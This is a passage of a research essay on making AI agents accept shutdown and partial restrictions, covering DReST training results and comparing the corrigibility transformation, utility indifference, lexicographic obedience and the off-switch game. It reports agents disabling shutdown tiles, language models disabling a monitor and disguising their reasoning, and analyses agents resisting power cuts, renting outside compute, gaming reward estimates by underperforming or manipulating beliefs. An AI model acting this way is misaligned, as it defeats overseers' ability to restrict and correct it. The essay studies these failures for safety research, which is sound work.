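The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button, and averaged 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, and scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents, since each mini-episode trained both behaviours. But Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each grid, so the results don't show whether an agent would choose randomly on a grid it hadn't seen.

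Cullen and colleagues tested this by training neural networks on 976 grids and evaluating them on others. They used two common training algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained five agents with each combination of algorithm and reward. The table gives average scores on the unseen grids.

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
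| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were also more useful on unseen grids, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. They suggest that random choice kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. With PPO, the ordinary agents did score higher for usefulness on the training grids, at 0.947 against 0.886. The comparison may favour DReST somewhat, because Cullen and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings for PPO with DReST and only 18 with the ordinary reward.

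Training on more varied grids made agents much more neutral on unseen ones. The researchers made the 976 training grids by rotating, reflecting and shifting 34 originals. In shorter training runs with PPO, agents trained only on the originals had a neutrality score of 0.524 on unseen grids, compared with 0.805 for those trained on the full set.

### Experiments on language models

In a later version of their work, Cullen and colleagues applied DReST to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 2,048 training prompts about tasks such as drafting a policy memo. Each prompt offered one good and one bad result at the default shutdown time, and one of each with extra running time. After training, both models split their choices almost evenly between the two good results, even on kinds of task they hadn't seen. Qwen's neutrality score rose from 0.009 to 0.998 and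 Llama's from 0.709 to 0.999.

They then tested whether the models would accept a lower score at each length to influence when they were shut down. In one prompt, a model writing a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, which gives the speech a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a later one, which gives it a 9. The model can spend time reducing the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the speech will then score 3 or 8. Doing so raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score at each length, so a length-neutral agent wouldn't do it.

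| Model | Average probability of paying | Share of prompts where paying is the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 0.620 | 0.594 |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.297 | 0.006 |
| Llama, before DReST | 0.418 | 0.530 |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.227 | 0.000 |

This is the best evidence so far that training an agent to choose randomly between lengths that are certain also makes it less willing to pay to change lengths that are uncertain. If the training had only made the agent more random, the probabilities would have moved towards one half, but they moved below it. Thornley's condition, however, requires the agent to refuse reliably. If Qwen paid with probability 0.297 at each of ten independent opportunities, it would have about a 97% chance of paying at least once. Always taking Qwen's most likely answer would almost eliminate these payments, but it would also replace its random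 choices between lengths with fixed ones.

The comparison is between models before and after DReST, so some of the change could come from training on questions in this format. But an earlier experiment with Llama-3.2-3B included a model fine-tuned with an ordinary reward, which chose to influence a human overseer in 91% of test prompts, compared with 47% for the model trained with DReST.

Llama also generalized too broadly from its training. In one set of control prompts, changing the shutdown time improved the score at every length, so a neutral agent should have changed it. Qwen usually did, but Llama tended not to. A model that made the same mistake about restriction levels might refuse useful work just because the work would affect its permissions.

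### A version for restriction levels

Nobody appears to have published a version of DReST for restriction levels, but the formula adapts easily. It uses length only to count earlier choices and to find the best possible score, and trainers can do both for levels.

Suppose every run on a grid lasts eight timesteps, and the agent starts next to three switches. Moving onto a switch sends the official signal that sets the agent's level for the rest of the run. At the full level the agent can move up to three squares per timestep, at the middle level two, and at the restricted level one. Reaching each switch takes one timestep, so no level costs more to choose than another. The reward for a coin becomes

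λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/3) × *c*/*m*

where *N* now counts earlier mini-episodes at the same level, and *m* is the best total score at that level.

Suppose that after nine mini-episodes, the agent has chosen the full level six times, the middle level twice and the restricted level once. An even split would be three each. The table shows the agent's reward in the tenth mini-episode if it collects everything available at the level it chooses, with λ = 0.9.

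| Level | Times chosen so far | Best score | Reward for the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 | 12 | 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 |
| Middle | 2 | 6 | 0.9⁻¹ ≈ 1.11 |
| Restricted | 1 | 3 | 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 |

The agent can't see these counts, but over many series it learns that favouring the full level earns less. It also learns to do its best at each level, since collecting coins worth 6 at the full level would earn only half of 0.73.

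The formula fails for any level where the agent can achieve nothing, because *m* would be zero. This would matter if trainers included "off" as a level that takes effect immediately. They could leave such levels out or give a small fixed reward for choosing them.

### Scoring a choice among three levels

With three levels, the neutrality score reaches its maximum of log₂3 ≈ 1.585 bits when the agent chooses them equally often. If it chooses the full level 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, the score is

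−(0.9 × log₂0.9) − 2 × (0.05 × log₂0.05) ≈ 0.57

The score is less informative with three levels than with two. An agent that chooses evenly between the full and middle levels and never chooses the restricted one scores 1 bit. An agent that chooses the full level 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time scores only 0.92 bits, even though it sometimes chooses the restricted level. The first agent reliably avoids that level, so it may accept losses to escape it. Trainers should therefore also report how often the agent chooses its least favoured level, and offer the levels in pairs, since Thornley defines a lack of preference by choices between two options.

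Random choice alone also doesn't show that the agent has a preferential gap, because it could be indifferent. Some of Thornley and colleagues' grids test for this difference in the case of length. DReST agents reliably chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose randomly between either of these and a short run with a coin worth 1. The same test for levels would compare a restricted run with two full-power runs of different value. The test would be more convincing if a single agent made all three choices, as Thornley and colleagues plan for length.

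### When the best score is unknown

On a small grid, a program can calculate the best possible score at each level, but nobody knows the best possible score for a legal brief or a year of managing a company's purchases. Length training has the same problem, and Thornley and colleagues suggest estimating *m* from samples of the agent's actual results. For levels, trainers could also run an ordinary agent at each fixed level and use its best results as the estimate.

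The estimates don't have to be exact. Thornley and colleagues trained agents without dividing by *m*, on a grid where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth between 0.01 and 100. With λ = 0.9, the neutrality score stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A score of 0.5 means the agent chooses its less favoured length about 11% of the time.

This tolerance follows from the formula. If trainers underestimate the best score at full power by half, the agent can earn twice as much there as they intended. But 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, so this advantage disappears once the agent has chosen full power about seven more times than the other level. With a tenfold error, it disappears after about 22 more choices of full power than of the other level. Trainers can correct larger errors by lowering λ, but choosing unevenly is then more likely to earn the most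 in a long series.

Errors in estimating the best score may be larger for levels than for lengths. Doubling the time for a task often improves the result only a little, whereas removing one tool can make the task impossible. An agent that needs a database might score 100 with access and 1 without it. If trainers estimated a single best score for both levels, they would be wrong by a factor of 100, which is beyond the range that worked on the grid. They would therefore need a separate estimate for each level and kind of task. If they based these estimates on the agent's own results, an agent that understood the scheme could perform badly at one level to keep the estimate low and make later rewards easier to earn.

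### Too many histories, and levels that are too similar

Each environment in the published experiments offers only two lengths, but four levels over ten timesteps give more than a million possible histories. A series of 64 mini-episodes can include at most 64 of them.

DReST would then miss an obvious preference. Consider an agent that never chooses the lowest level but picks randomly among the other three at each timestep. It has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories to choose from, so the chance that any history comes up twice in a series of 64 is about 3%. DReST reduces an agent's reward when it repeats a history, and this agent almost never does, so it can avoid the lowest level while losing almost no reward.

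Trainers could fix this by counting choices at each switch instead of whole histories. They would start every mini-episode in a series from the same point in the same history, such as two timesteps at full power followed by one at the middle level, and let the agent choose only the next level. With four levels, *k* would then be 4. An agent that chose evenly at every point would also choose evenly among whole histories. Trainers would have to sample the starting points and hope that the agent behaved the same way at the others. Cullen and colleagues got better results with more varied grids, which gives some reason to expect this, but rotating a grid changes much less than reordering a month of permissions.

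Cullen and colleagues mention another method that might suit levels better. It penalises an agent for departing from a reference policy that chooses at random. The reference policy could choose evenly among the levels at each switch, so trainers wouldn't need to count anything. They have not yet compared this method with DReST.

Similar levels cause a different problem, because DReST treats every level as equally distinct. If the four levels were 100%, 99%, 98% and 10% of full computing power, an agent with a perfect neutrality score would spend three quarters of its runs at nearly full power. A neural network might also treat the first three as a single option and choose it half the time. Its neutrality score would then be about 1.79 bits out of a possible 2, which looks good. The few settings suggested earlier would avoid much of this if they were clearly different.

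Thornley hopes that neutrality about length will generalise well because length is simple and easy to observe. A permissions record makes the commanded level about as easy to observe, but a history of changing permissions is more complicated to learn about than length.

### Learning the wrong kind of neutrality

In the grid with three switches, the commanded level always determines the agent's speed. An agent could therefore learn to choose randomly between speeds instead of between commanded levels, and it would earn the same reward either way. The difference would appear only in deployment, when an agent neutral about its actual capacity would refuse to buy a useful tool.

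Trainers could separate an agent's level from its speed by giving some grids a pair of boots that makes the agent faster without changing its level. Because *N* counts only levels, an agent that took the boots whenever they helped would earn more than one that took them half the time. Other grids could include a broken switch that changes the agent's recorded level but not its speed. Length training has a similar ambiguity between receiving the shutdown signal and ceasing to function, but nothing in the published grids disables the agent before the signal arrives.

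### From choosing a level to being given one

The agent sets its own level in training, but its operators would normally set it in deployment. Length training has the same mismatch, since its agents press a button to decide when they shut down. The danger with levels is that an agent trained to use switches will keep changing its own permissions at random whenever it can do so freely.

Trainers can mix in runs where the operators fix the level and the agent only has to work. The formula needs no change for these runs, because when only one level is available, *k* is 1 and *N* is *i* − 1, so the exponent is zero and the agent gets an ordinary reward. Trainers could also offer choices between lotteries, such as an 80% or a 20% chance of restriction, where the agent loses nothing by choosing either. But an agent trained to choose randomly among such lotteries would still change the odds about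 half the time in such cases, which is another reason to prevent it from changing its own permissions.

It is harder to predict whether such an agent would refuse to sacrifice anything to change its level. As discussed earlier, this condition is less secure for levels than for lengths, because users often want the agent to have more capacity. The results for length are encouraging, since the models became less willing to give something up for a longer run even though the longer run in those prompts was also the more valuable one.

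### An experiment to separate the effects

Researchers could easily adapt the language-model prompts. A training prompt might offer good and bad versions of a memo with a $100 research budget, and better versions with a $1,000 budget. Researchers could then train one group of models with DReST on lengths, a second on budgets, a third on both, and a fourth with an ordinary reward. The fourth group would show how much of any change comes from practice with the format.

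All four groups would then face two kinds of test, one where they could accept a lower score at each length to make a longer run more likely, and one where they could accept a lower score at each budget to make the larger budget more likely. If neutrality is specific to what the trainers sorted by, training on lengths should reduce these sacrifices only in the first kind of test. If it reduced them in both, the models might have learned a general reluctance to change their circumstances, as Llama seems to have done. Control prompts in which a larger budget improves the result at every level would help detect this, as would prompts offering a useful tool within the existing budget.

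The tests should also vary the severity of the restriction. The prompts in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) let a model choose one, two or three points, but choosing three brings a period of human oversight or shutdown, with severity graded from 0 to 10. The penalty is certain in this format, so a neutral model should choose randomly between two points without it and three points with it. To test whether a model gives up points to avoid restriction, researchers would have to vary the probability of restriction and, at each level, give the model fewer points for making restriction less likely. To detect the limited preferential gaps described earlier, the tests should cover a wider range of severity than the training prompts.

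Such tests would not show whether a model satisfies Neutrality+. Cullen and colleagues planned to measure whether DReST agents follow it, but the test they report covers only the weaker condition. For levels, researchers could offer plans that do better at one level and worse at another, and check whether changing the probabilities of the levels changes the model's choice. They should also test the same models with real permissions in a working software environment, because a model that gives up one point in a hypothetical question may behave differently when a restriction prevents it from finishing a task.

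## Do other designs accept partial restrictions more easily?

Level-neutrality depends on training an agent to have preferential gaps. Researchers have proposed several other ways to make agents accept correction, mostly for shutdown or changes of goal. A single case shows how each would handle a partial restriction.

Suppose an agent has ten hours to process invoices, at 100 an hour. After five hours, its operators plan to order a cut that halves its computing power and its speed. It would process 1,000 invoices without the cut and 750 with it. The agent has two opportunities to get around this:

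- Before the order, it can give up 20 invoices to stop the operators from sending it, for a total of 980.
- After the order, it can give up 20 invoices to rent outside processors that restore its speed, also for a total of 980.

A level-neutral agent that sorts runs by commanded level doesn't interfere with the order, because that would lose it 20 invoices whether or not the cut went ahead. But it rents the processors, because renting them doesn't change its commanded level.

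### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's corrigibility transformation, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, constructs a new goal from an agent's existing one. It first lets the agent refuse, without penalty, any update that arrives through a designated channel, such as an official button. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson's online post about the idea, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. An agent that can refuse without penalty has no reason to give anything up to prevent the request.

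The second step removes the reason to refuse. Each action *a* now includes a decision to refuse updates (*a*₀) or accept them (*a*₁). The new reward is

*R*(*s*, *a*ᵢ) = *Q*(*s*, *a*₀) + δ if the agent accepts, and *Q*(*s*, *a*₀) if it refuses

where *Q*(*s*, *a*₀) is the total reward the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes the action in state *s* and refuses updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent cares only about this immediate reward. It therefore chooses the action that would be best if it refused updates, and then accepts them.

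The table applies this to the halved computing power, treating the task as a single decision.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on and refuse the cut | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Carry on and accept the cut | 750 | 1,000 + δ |
| Prevent the order and refuse cuts | 980 | 980 |
| Prevent the order and accept cuts | 980 | 980 + δ |

The transformed agent carries on and accepts the cut. It would do the same for a cut of any size, so trainers don't have to divide restrictions into levels.

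Hudson tested the transformation on a grid where an agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal. Each tile had a 90% chance of shutting the agent down unless the agent had pressed a button to disable it, but only one tile was a designated shutdown channel. With both tiles active, agents trained on the transformed goal accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum possible. Agents with an ordinary reward accepted it in 6%. Even without the option to refuse, ordinary agents learned in 62.5% of runs to press the button that disabled the designated tile.

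In a second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking certain fruit usually triggered an update that changed which fruit they wanted. Transformed agents accepted the update 95% to 98% of the time, depending on how much fruit was available, compared with about 5% for ordinary agents. A large bonus for being updated worked nearly as well when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

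Hudson also gave three language models coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, and told them to cheat. A monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of cases on average. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, this rate fell to 1.0%, and the rate at which they tried to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. But the prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor without doing so, so they may have disabled it less often mainly because they were following this instruction. Hudson suggests using the transformed goal in training as a further test.

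### Can a restriction count as an update?

None of these experiments reduced an agent's capacity while leaving its goal unchanged. In Hudson's model, an update replaces the agent's goal, and computing power is part of the environment. A goal is corrigible if the agent would choose the same actions even if designated updates never replaced its goal. Halving an agent's computing power does not replace its goal, so an agent with a corrigible goal could still resist every such reduction.

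Hudson also defines a stronger property. A goal is *interruptible* if, in addition, the agent's choices don't depend on how an update would change its environment. This would cover a restriction that arrived together with a new goal. Hudson briefly considers updates that affect both goals and capabilities, but only to deal with an agent that might want to accept such an update.

The formula doesn't require the order to change a goal, but it does require the agent to have a real ability to refuse. The online post says that training must let some refusals succeed, so that the agent's predictions about refusing stay accurate. Operators would therefore have to give the agent a veto over its own computing power, at least at first, which level-neutrality doesn't require. If training failed, the agent could use the veto.

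A more serious problem arises after the agent accepts the cut. Unlike an agent that has accepted a new goal or shut down, an agent with half its computing power still has its original goal and can act on it. With five hours left, it expects to process 250 invoices if it carries on and 480 if it rents outside processors. Renting scores higher under the original goal, so it also scores higher under the transformed one. The agent would also give up 20 invoices to persuade its operators to restore its power later, because it assumes in its predictions that it will keep pursuing the original goal, which favours accepting more power.

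Operators could send a new goal along with the cut, such as processing invoices without using more than half the usual computing power. The transformed agent would accept this goal as readily as any other. But the new goal would have to make exceeding the limit worse than losing 230 invoices, or the agent would still rent the processors. Operators would also have to transform the new goal so that the agent would accept later changes, including a return to full power.

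### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, the compensation scheme mentioned earlier. It gives the agent the same utility from shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. Hudson describes a later version by Koen Holtman, which adds a term to the agent's utility function to cancel the expected effect of a change of goal.

Partial restrictions fit this design easily. The compensation for any cut is the utility the agent expects at its old level minus the utility it expects at its new one. Here that is worth 250 invoices, which brings the agent's total back to 1,000. Preventing the order would give it a total of only 980, so it doesn't interfere.

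But the compensation has to be accurate. If trainers set it at 200, accepting the cut is worth 950, and the agent would give up some invoices to prevent the order. If they set it at 300, accepting is worth 1,050, and the agent would give up almost 50 invoices to cause the cut. A level-neutral agent compares outcomes only within each level, so nobody has to estimate what the agent loses by moving between levels.

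Trainers could base the compensation on the agent's own estimates, but this would give the agent an incentive to manipulate its own beliefs. If it convinced itself that it would have processed 2,000 invoices at full power, it would receive 1,250 in compensation instead of 250. The online post lists this incentive as a known flaw of utility indifference. Hudson's transformation avoids it by giving the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it carries the action out, so the action can't affect the reward.

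If operators compensated the agent for every order, including orders that raised its level, it would gain nothing by persuading them to restore its power, because they would deduct 250 when they did so. But renting outside processors involves no order and so no deduction, so the agent would rent them, as a level-neutral agent does.

### Planning for a cut that is likely to come

Thornley objects that an agent with utility indifference acts as if it won't be shut down, and so takes on projects that lose more than they gain. The same applies to restrictions. Suppose the agent can spend time worth 100 invoices at the start of the task on a program that will add 150 invoices after the fifth hour, but only at full power. The cut is 90% likely, so building the program loses 100 − 0.1 × 150 = 85 invoices on average.

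The indifferent agent builds the program anyway. If the cut comes, its compensation includes the 150 invoices the program would have added, so it expects to gain 50 either way. An agent with Hudson's transformed goal also builds it, because it chooses the action that would be best if it refused the cut. Hudson's definition of corrigibility requires the agent to choose as if updates would never take effect.

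Level-neutral agents also ignore how likely the cut is, but they still consider what would happen if it came. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, the agent counts a gain of 50 invoices at full power and a loss of 100 at half power, so it doesn't build the program. If the program added 250 invoices, the gain at full power would be 150 and the agent would build it, even though this would lose 75 invoices on average. Trainers could correct this by giving full power less weight. They can't do this with the other two designs, which give the restricted outcome no weight.

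### A separate instruction

Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon propose a different approach in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They describe each of an agent's options as a pair [*a*, *x*], where *a* is 1 if the agent shuts down and 0 if it doesn't, and *x* is what it does about its task. The human's command, *a*\*, takes the same two values. The agent should never block a shutdown the human has commanded or cause one the human hasn't. Its preferences about the task also shouldn't depend on the shutdown instruction, or the reverse.

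Benavoli and colleagues show that the agent's utility must then be a sum of two parts, one for the shutdown variable and one for the task. To meet the first two requirements, the shutdown part must depend on the command. The simplest version gives the agent a bonus γ whenever *a* = *a*\*. This bonus must exceed anything the agent could gain on its task by disobeying. If one order covers many tasks, the possible gain has no fixed limit, so no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus would make all obedient acts equally good, so the agent couldn't choose between them.

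They therefore use a *lexicographic* utility, which works like alphabetical order. The agent first compares two acts by whether they obey the command, and compares their results on the task only if they tie. Such preferences are *non-Archimedean*, meaning no amount of the less important good can make up for a loss of the more important one.

The incomplete preferences in the title belong to the human, whereas in Thornley's proposal they belong to the agent. Someone who has to choose between two answers she can't compare may choose differently on different days. An agent that assumes she can always compare them will treat these choices as mistakes, and if it is also certain that it knows what she wants, it will never defer to her. Letting her say that she can't compare the answers removes this problem. However, the agent obeys a shutdown command because of the lexicographic part, not the incomplete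 preferences.

The shutdown variable can take more than two values. Let *a* be the share of computing power the agent uses from any source, and *a*\* the most it may use. The first part of its utility is 1 if *a* is at most *a*\* and 0 otherwise. After an order to halve its power, it compares these options:

- Keep to the limit: [1, 750]
- Rent outside processors: [0, 980]

The agent keeps to the limit. The same rule works for any number of levels, although one of the original assumptions may fail. A slow, thorough method might be better than a quick one at full power but worse at half power, so the agent's preferences about how to do its task would depend on its level. The utility then needn't be a simple sum. But the lexicographic rule still works if the second part depends on both the level and the method, because the agent still compares obedience first.

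Uncertainty causes more trouble for an agent that puts obedience first. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects. But a limit on computing power applies for hours, and almost anything the agent does could exceed it by accident. Suppose normal work carries a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit, and constant checking reduces the chance to 0.01% but leaves time for only ten invoices. The agent would check constantly, because it puts any reduction in that risk ahead of processing more invoices.

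This design also leaves out time, as Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't deal with an agent that gives something up now to influence a later command. In the invoice case, the agent can obey whatever command it receives, but it will still prevent the order, because it gets [1, 980] by preventing it and [1, 750] by waiting for it and obeying. Trainers could add a rule against interfering with commands, but they would then have to anticipate every kind of interference.

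Learning such preferences from examples may also be difficult. If the examples don't record what the human commanded, the agent may learn that shutting down is always better, or always worse, depending on which was more common in the examples. With several levels of restriction, it would need examples for each. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building in the part about obedience and learning only the part about the task, but leave open how to do so.

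### Treating a request as evidence

The designs so far don't require an agent to care why its operators want to restrict it. In the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent wants what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The agent can act, do nothing, or let the human decide.

Suppose the invoice agent cares only about what is good for its company. Keeping full power would produce 250 more invoices, worth $1 each. But there is an even chance that another department needs the processors for work worth $600, and the operators know whether it does. Compared with giving up half its power, the agent expects the following results for the company:

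- Keep full power: $250 − (0.5 × $600) = −$50
- Let the operators decide: (0.5 × $250) + (0.5 × $0) = $125

The agent lets the operators decide. If they order the cut, it infers that the other department needs the processors. It then has no reason to rent replacements unless they are worth more to the company than they cost. It also has no reason to prevent the order, since the order gives it useful information.

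Thorstad uses similar reasoning to argue that a shutdown request is evidence of danger. This evidence is stronger if people can say how worried they are. An agent that respects human preferences may also care about the disobedience itself. It can be indifferent to whether it has touched a button only when nobody has asked it to shut down.

An agent that wants its operators to make good decisions avoids several disadvantages of level-neutrality. It would tell them about a mistaken spending cap or ask for a permission it needed. When planning, it would also consider how likely a cut was.

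However, the agent has to believe that its operators know something it doesn't. If it is certain that nobody else needs the processors, and thinks its operators order unnecessary cuts 20% of the time, it expects $250 from keeping full power and $200 from letting them decide. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that an agent certain of what a human wants will never defer to a human who sometimes makes mistakes. Hudson adds that a request isn't always good evidence when information is incomplete. For example, an agent five hours into a task may know about a deadline that its operators have forgotten.

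Partial restrictions are probably harder for this approach than emergency shutdowns. A demand to stop immediately suggests that something is badly wrong, whereas a cut in computing power suggests a modest problem, which the agent may think matters less than its task. Operators could give a reason with each order, but the agent could then disagree with the reason.

The main objection is that the agent must already care about what people want. In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson writes that the off-switch game skips most of the alignment problem by assuming this. An agent that cares only about the number of invoices can learn from the order that another department needs its processors and still rent replacements at the company's expense.

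Thorstad replies that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That seems right, but it is less reassuring about restrictions. An agent could care enough about people to stop before a disaster and still think its operators were wrong to halve its computing power.

### What each design assumes

The table shows how each design handles the two opportunities in the invoice case, assuming the operators apply Hudson's transformation to the cut without sending a new goal.

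| Design | Leaves the order alone | Keeps to the limit | What it needs that level-neutrality doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-neutrality | Yes | No | – |
| Corrigibility transformation | Yes | No | A real ability to refuse the order |
| Utility indifference | Yes | No | Compensation that matches the loss |
| Separate instruction | No | Yes | Strict priority for obedience |
| Request as evidence | If it trusts its operators | If it trusts its operators | An agent that wants what its operators want |

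The corrigibility transformation also assumes that the agent judges actions by what they cause. In the online post, Hudson expects training to produce such agents, but acknowledges that others strongly disagree.

Level-neutrality requires trainers to produce preferential gaps and decide in advance which kinds of restriction to sort by. It also requires that resisting leave the agent worse off at some level and better off at none. The other four designs work with complete preferences and don't require trainers to sort runs into cells. Hudson's transformation also requires interference to use up some resources, but it doesn't need a separate comparison at each level.

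Level-neutrality and the separate instruction have opposite weaknesses, which suggests combining them. An agent could have no preference between runs with different commands, and put obedience first among runs with the same command. It would not prevent the order, because doing so would mean 20 fewer invoices under either command. Once the order arrived, it would keep to the limit, because renting processors would be disobedient.

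However, giving obedience strict priority would conflict with Thornley's derivation of Neutrality+, which relies on a von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom that rules out goods that no amount of anything else can outweigh. A finite bonus for obedience would satisfy the axioms and avoid the endless checking. It would need to be worth more than 230 invoices here, and more than 2,300 if a single breach would bring the same gain on each of ten such tasks.
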